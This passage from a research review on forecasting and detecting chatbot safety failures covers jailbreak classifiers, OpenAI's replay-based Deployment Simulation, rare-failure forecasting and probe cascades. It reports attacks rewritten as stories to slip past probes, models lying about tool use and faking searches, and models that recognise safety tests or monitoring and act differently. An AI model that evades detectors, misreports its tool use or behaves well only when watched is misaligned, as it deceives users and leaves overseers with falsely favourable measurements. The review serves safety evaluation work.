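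They then retrained the classifier every week, using its own classifications of the new prompts as labels. With the false alarm rate held at 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period fell from about 4% to 0.3%. That was as good as retraining with the true labels.

This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's classifier could still detect most of the next week's. Starting with one week of labelled data instead of a month made the method less reliable. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for retraining on true labels.

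The method can't be expected to work on a completely new kind of attack, because the classifier would label it harmless and then be retrained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that weren't in the data. The retrained classifier caught only 10% of the prompts that drew harmful replies for one kind and 14% for the other.

A second detector caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks, but it has to run a model. When a reply looks harmful, the detector separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the new replies contain at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak. The result comes too late to block the first reply, but it can supply labelled examples for a predictor that runs before generation.

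The decline over nine months may understate the problem. About three quarters of the jailbreaks are simulated, drawn from an archived website according to how popular each one was at the time. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so the data reflects changes in which jailbreaks were popular rather than deliberate attempts to evade detection.

Kramár and colleagues came closer to testing evasion. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite hacking requests as stories and used another model to check that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful replies. Their chosen probe missed 42% of these prompts, compared with 9% of ordinary short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. The rewriting took one attempt per prompt, and a more elaborate method that learned from failed attempts did little better. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods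 do little to stop a determined attacker, who could keep trying until a prompt got through.

### Training on more kinds of prompt

Training on a wider range of prompts can help a lot when a team knows which kinds its training data lacks. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on hacking requests buried in very long prompts, many close to a million tokens. The table shows the share of attacks each classifier missed.

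| Classifier | Short attacks | Long attacks | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10% | 88% | 2% | 43% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9% | 1% | 3% | 36% |
| Rolling-window probe, trained on short prompts | 9% | 3% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 9% | 21% |

An attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens in the prompt, so a short harmful request can have little effect on the result when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Adding long prompts to the training data almost eliminated the misses on long attacks, but training took 22 times as much compute. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well without long prompts in its training data. It averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, so the length of the prompt matters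 much less.

Both remedies depended on knowing that long prompts were the problem, and they helped far less with attacks rewritten as stories. A team can add the kinds of prompt it has thought of to the training data, but it has to leave some other kind out to estimate how the predictor will handle kinds the team didn't anticipate.

### Whether an inconclusive verdict helps

Letting a predictor decline to decide helps on unfamiliar prompts only if it is still less confident where it is more often wrong. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested this with models that find names in financial text. On familiar text, the models made errors in 34.3% of sentences. Answering only the 40% of sentences where they were most confident reduced this to below 2%. On somewhat different text, declining most sentences reduced the error rate from 58.8% to roughly 15–25%.

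On the least familiar text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence measure separated out a usefully large group of correct ones. Even a perfect measure would have left only about 5% of the sentences to accept. Declining to answer therefore helps little when a system is wrong almost everywhere, except as a way to switch the system off.

Confidence can also become misleading. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added cloud and blur to satellite images and tested models that interpret them. On clear images, declining to answer on the 10% where a model was least confident improved its accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank to zero as the images got worse, and it became a loss for the most overconfident models, which were right more often on the images they declined than on the ones they kept.

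These experiments concern other tasks, but a prompt predictor can fail in the same way, and adaptive attackers will look for prompts that it labels harmless with high confidence. The predictor's confidence is more useful if the team has prepared it for unfamiliar inputs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier work on question answering by Kamath and colleagues, in which a model trained to predict errors improved when given some examples from outside the original domain.

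Referral did seem to help Kramár and colleagues, whose test prompts all differed in some way from the training prompts. They accepted the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the 8% of prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. It still misses any attack to which the probe gives a very low score, because Flash never receives it.

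However confident the probe is, a separate check for unfamiliar prompts could refer some of these cases. Fomin identified datasets from activations, which suggests such a check is feasible, but recognising a known dataset is easier than noticing a new one. Like SelfOracle, the monitor for self-driving cars, the check would raise false alarms on harmless new inputs and miss failures on ordinary-looking ones.

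## Evidence from real traffic

A company that already runs a chatbot can test its forecasts on real user messages, which benchmarks only imitate. OpenAI has published the most detailed test of this kind. It gives old conversations to a new model and counts how often the new replies go wrong, rather than using a classifier to predict failures.

### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. They delete everything after each message, and the unreleased model writes a new reply. GPT-5 Thinking grades the reply for 20 kinds of failure, and the share of replies that fail is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's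 real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Some of the 20 failures are disallowed content, such as harassment or sexual material. Others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. An automated audit also searches the replies for failures that nobody has listed yet. In hindsight, it would have found "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1. In this failure, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This result is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the failure was fairly common.

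The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying details. They also excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

### How close the forecasts came

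OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
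|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was almost exactly right, although the rate had tripled since GPT-5.2. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. It implied that the problem would nearly disappear, but that rate also tripled.

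OpenAI's usual safety tests use "challenging prompts", which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues converted the test scores into predicted failure rates by fitting earlier models' scores to those models' real rates. Deployment Simulation came closer than these predictions to GPT-5.4's real rate in six of the nine categories that both methods cover. Over three releases, 13 of the rates that both methods cover rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so for 7.

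A much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one, predicted the rates nearly as well as Deployment Simulation. Deployment Simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories and did no better on the study's main score. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, both methods have a median error of about 1.5. Deployment Simulation helped mainly where behaviour changed. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

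Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before they looked at the results. The original forecasts had no statistically clear advantage over either alternative. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes in the comparisons, and both corrections made Deployment Simulation look worse. The advantage over challenging prompts is therefore promising but needs a test with forecasts registered before a release.

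The forecasts and the outcomes also come from the same grader, so many of its mistakes cancel out. If it missed half the hateful replies, both numbers would be half what they should be, and the forecast would still look accurate. The comparison shows how well a replay predicts the grader's verdicts on real traffic, but not how often the model fails.

### Changed traffic or an imperfect replay

A forecast can be wrong because users send different messages to the new model, or because the replay differs from the live service. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. These conversations contained the messages users had sent to GPT-5.4, so any remaining gap between the replay and the live service came from the replay. They isolated the effect of the changed messages by comparing GPT-5.4's replies to old and new conversations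 in the same replay system.

The imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replies were generated with different software from the live service, a difference they have since fixed.

Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web page or a file may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff. They then showed a judge model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated session as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing,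 when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool results and read-only network services.

Changes in traffic harmed replay-based predictions far less than unfamiliar datasets harmed the probes. One reason is that a replay runs the model itself instead of using a classifier to predict how it will treat an unfamiliar prompt, so only the mix of prompts has to stay similar. The mix also had little time to change, since the GPT-5.2 conversations end in January 2026 and the GPT-5.4 ones begin in March. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence about a release that suddenly lets users do something new.

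In the typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week within one release than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the live models may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

### From rates to single prompts

Deployment Simulation runs the model on every sampled prompt and produces one rate per kind of failure for a whole release, so it is not a pre-generation predictor. An operator can't use a forecast of 25 hateful replies in 100,000 to identify which 25 prompts to stop.

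The failures that a predictor for single prompts would have to find are rare. GPT-5.4's measured rates for the 11 kinds of disallowed content add up to 0.31% of real replies, and the actual share is lower if some replies belong to several kinds. In the test set of Mishra and colleagues, 3.56% of replies were harmful. If their DeBERTa classifier kept the same fail recall and false-alarm rate at a base rate of 0.31%, its precision would drop from 46% to about 7%, which means nearly 14 false alarms for each harmful reply it caught.

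A replay could also supply training data for such a predictor, because it pairs real messages with the new model's own failures before the release. Williams and colleagues did not try this. The rarest failures would provide very few examples. The forecast rate for extremist content was 1.3 in 100,000, so 200,000 replays would produce two or three cases.

OpenAI says the method can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

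### What an outsider could do

Only the company that runs a chatbot has its users' messages. To see how well an outside auditor could do, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Researchers collected the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share what they wrote.

Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. They were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better on a given failure, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor using this public data could therefore distinguish a failure that affects one reply in a thousand from one that affects one in a hundred thousand, but could easily miss a doubling in a failure's rate.

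The grader uses a model's private reasoning to judge dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't see that reasoning either. Without it, the average error for dishonesty failures rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', because its conversations come from ChatGPT.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

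A test with no failures can still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these to forecast what would happen with far more prompts. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model gives a particular bad reply. They convert it to a score,

s = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Among the most dangerous prompts, the scores often follow a straight line:

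ln(share of prompts that score above s) ≈ a × s + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer prompts.

Suppose a team tests 999 prompts. The most dangerous one produces the bad reply with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the tenth most dangerous with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method estimates that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the first probability and one in 100 exceeds the second. Drawing the line through just these two points, for simplicity, gives the last two rows of the table.

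| How rare the prompt is | Score | Probability of the bad reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | Forecast |

The score rises by 0.29 for each tenfold increase in rarity. The team has never seen a prompt with more than a 0.1% chance of producing the bad reply, but it forecasts that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce it about 2% of the time.

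Rare failures also become likely over many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) also assumes independence when estimating failure probabilities from repeated runs. Broadwater warns that replies from a live service may be correlated, which would make the margins of error too narrow.

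Jones and colleagues tested their method on Claude models, with questions about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. About a third of all the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

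Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but misses replies that reveal the same information in different words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and searched them for a revealing keyword, and the forecasts remained accurate.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model gets in use. Jones and colleagues ensured this by having a model write all the questions and drawing both sets from the same pool. The 86% figure is therefore evidence that the method works for a hundred times more prompts, but not that it works for different kinds of prompts. Real prompts can change because attackers adapt them to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it.

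Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real messages from WildChat that were marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models. This can happen when a small sample lacks a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned a small model so that its risks lay closer to a straight line, which cut the squared error on new toxic prompts to about a third and barely changed the model otherwise.

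### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger check

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described classifiers for judging individual requests to live services. In both designs, a probe checks every request using almost no extra compute, and a larger model examines only the cases that the probe can't settle. The larger model serves the same purpose as the simulator after an inconclusive verdict.

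*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe computes a score from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and updates it as the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%).

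For a month from December 1, 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which scored requests without acting on the scores. Out of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 to the second classifier, and the system flagged about 500, fewer than 1% of those sent. An earlier version had refused 3,800 per million. Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they lead only to a second check.

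The false-alarm rate is at most the flag rate of 0.05%, since some of the flags may be correct. But most flags could still be false alarms. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with such weapons, a million exchanges would contain ten attempts, and at least 490 of the 500 flags would be false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many harmful exchanges the system missed in real traffic. Their evidence on misses comes from hired testers, who found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours of testing.

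The system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as an earlier design in which one large classifier read every exchange. It costs 3.5% as much to run as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues also provide a rare measurement of how a threshold set on public data performs in real use. They set the thresholds of three earlier designs aiming to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On real traffic, the three refused less than planned, between 0.036% and 0.073%. It is unknown whether the shift to real traffic also caused more misses.

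Anthropic's probe monitors the reply as the model writes it, so much of the system's work is early detection. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system to detect requests for help with hacking. It uses only the prompt, so it can decide before the model produces any output. The version described earlier sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a second check. Another version cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash alone and still had a lower error, so it can have sent at most about 2% of prompts to Flash.

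Google now uses probes like these in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the live service. In their tests, the probe alone wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, and Flash wrongly flagged 0.3%. Both rates are well above the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, although the two companies were looking for different kinds of misuse.

Long prompts were the most expensive shift for Google to handle, because training on them cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Changing the probe's design was cheaper, but some designs wrongly flagged many harmless long prompts. One, which scored a prompt by its most suspicious individual tokens, flagged 44% of them, compared with 1.9% of harmless short prompts. The long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, and among so many, a few are likely to look suspicious by chance. The rolling-window probe,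 which averages over ten tokens at a time, wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the long prompts.

### When a model recognises a test

Predictors learn from verdicts on past replies, and many of those replies come from tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the verdicts will understate how often it fails in real use.

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 2% of requests of a certain kind in ordinary use. In tests, it recognises nine out of ten such requests as tests and never fails on those. The measured failure rate is then 0.2%, and adding more test prompts won't correct it. Under the guardrail penalties used earlier, a predictor trained on these results would let the requests through, although their true failure rate is high enough that it should refer them for a check.

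A predictor might also learn to detect tests. If its training data mixes test prompts with real messages, signs of a test will tend to appear alongside safe replies. The predictor could then treat a test-like format as evidence that a prompt is safe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. Its tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), notes that some of the properties are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

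OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests are. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests. The traditional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

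The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's private reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They found such statements in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests.

These results make replayed conversations a better source of failure labels than traditional tests, at least for failures common enough to appear in them. However, the measurements come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own chat conversations. A newer model may detect smaller differences, such as an odd result from a simulated tool, and a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. To check whether recognising tests changes the model's behaviour, a team can compare its failure rate on real messages after release with its rate on closely matched test prompts. If it fails more often on the real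 messages, the test labels are probably too favourable.
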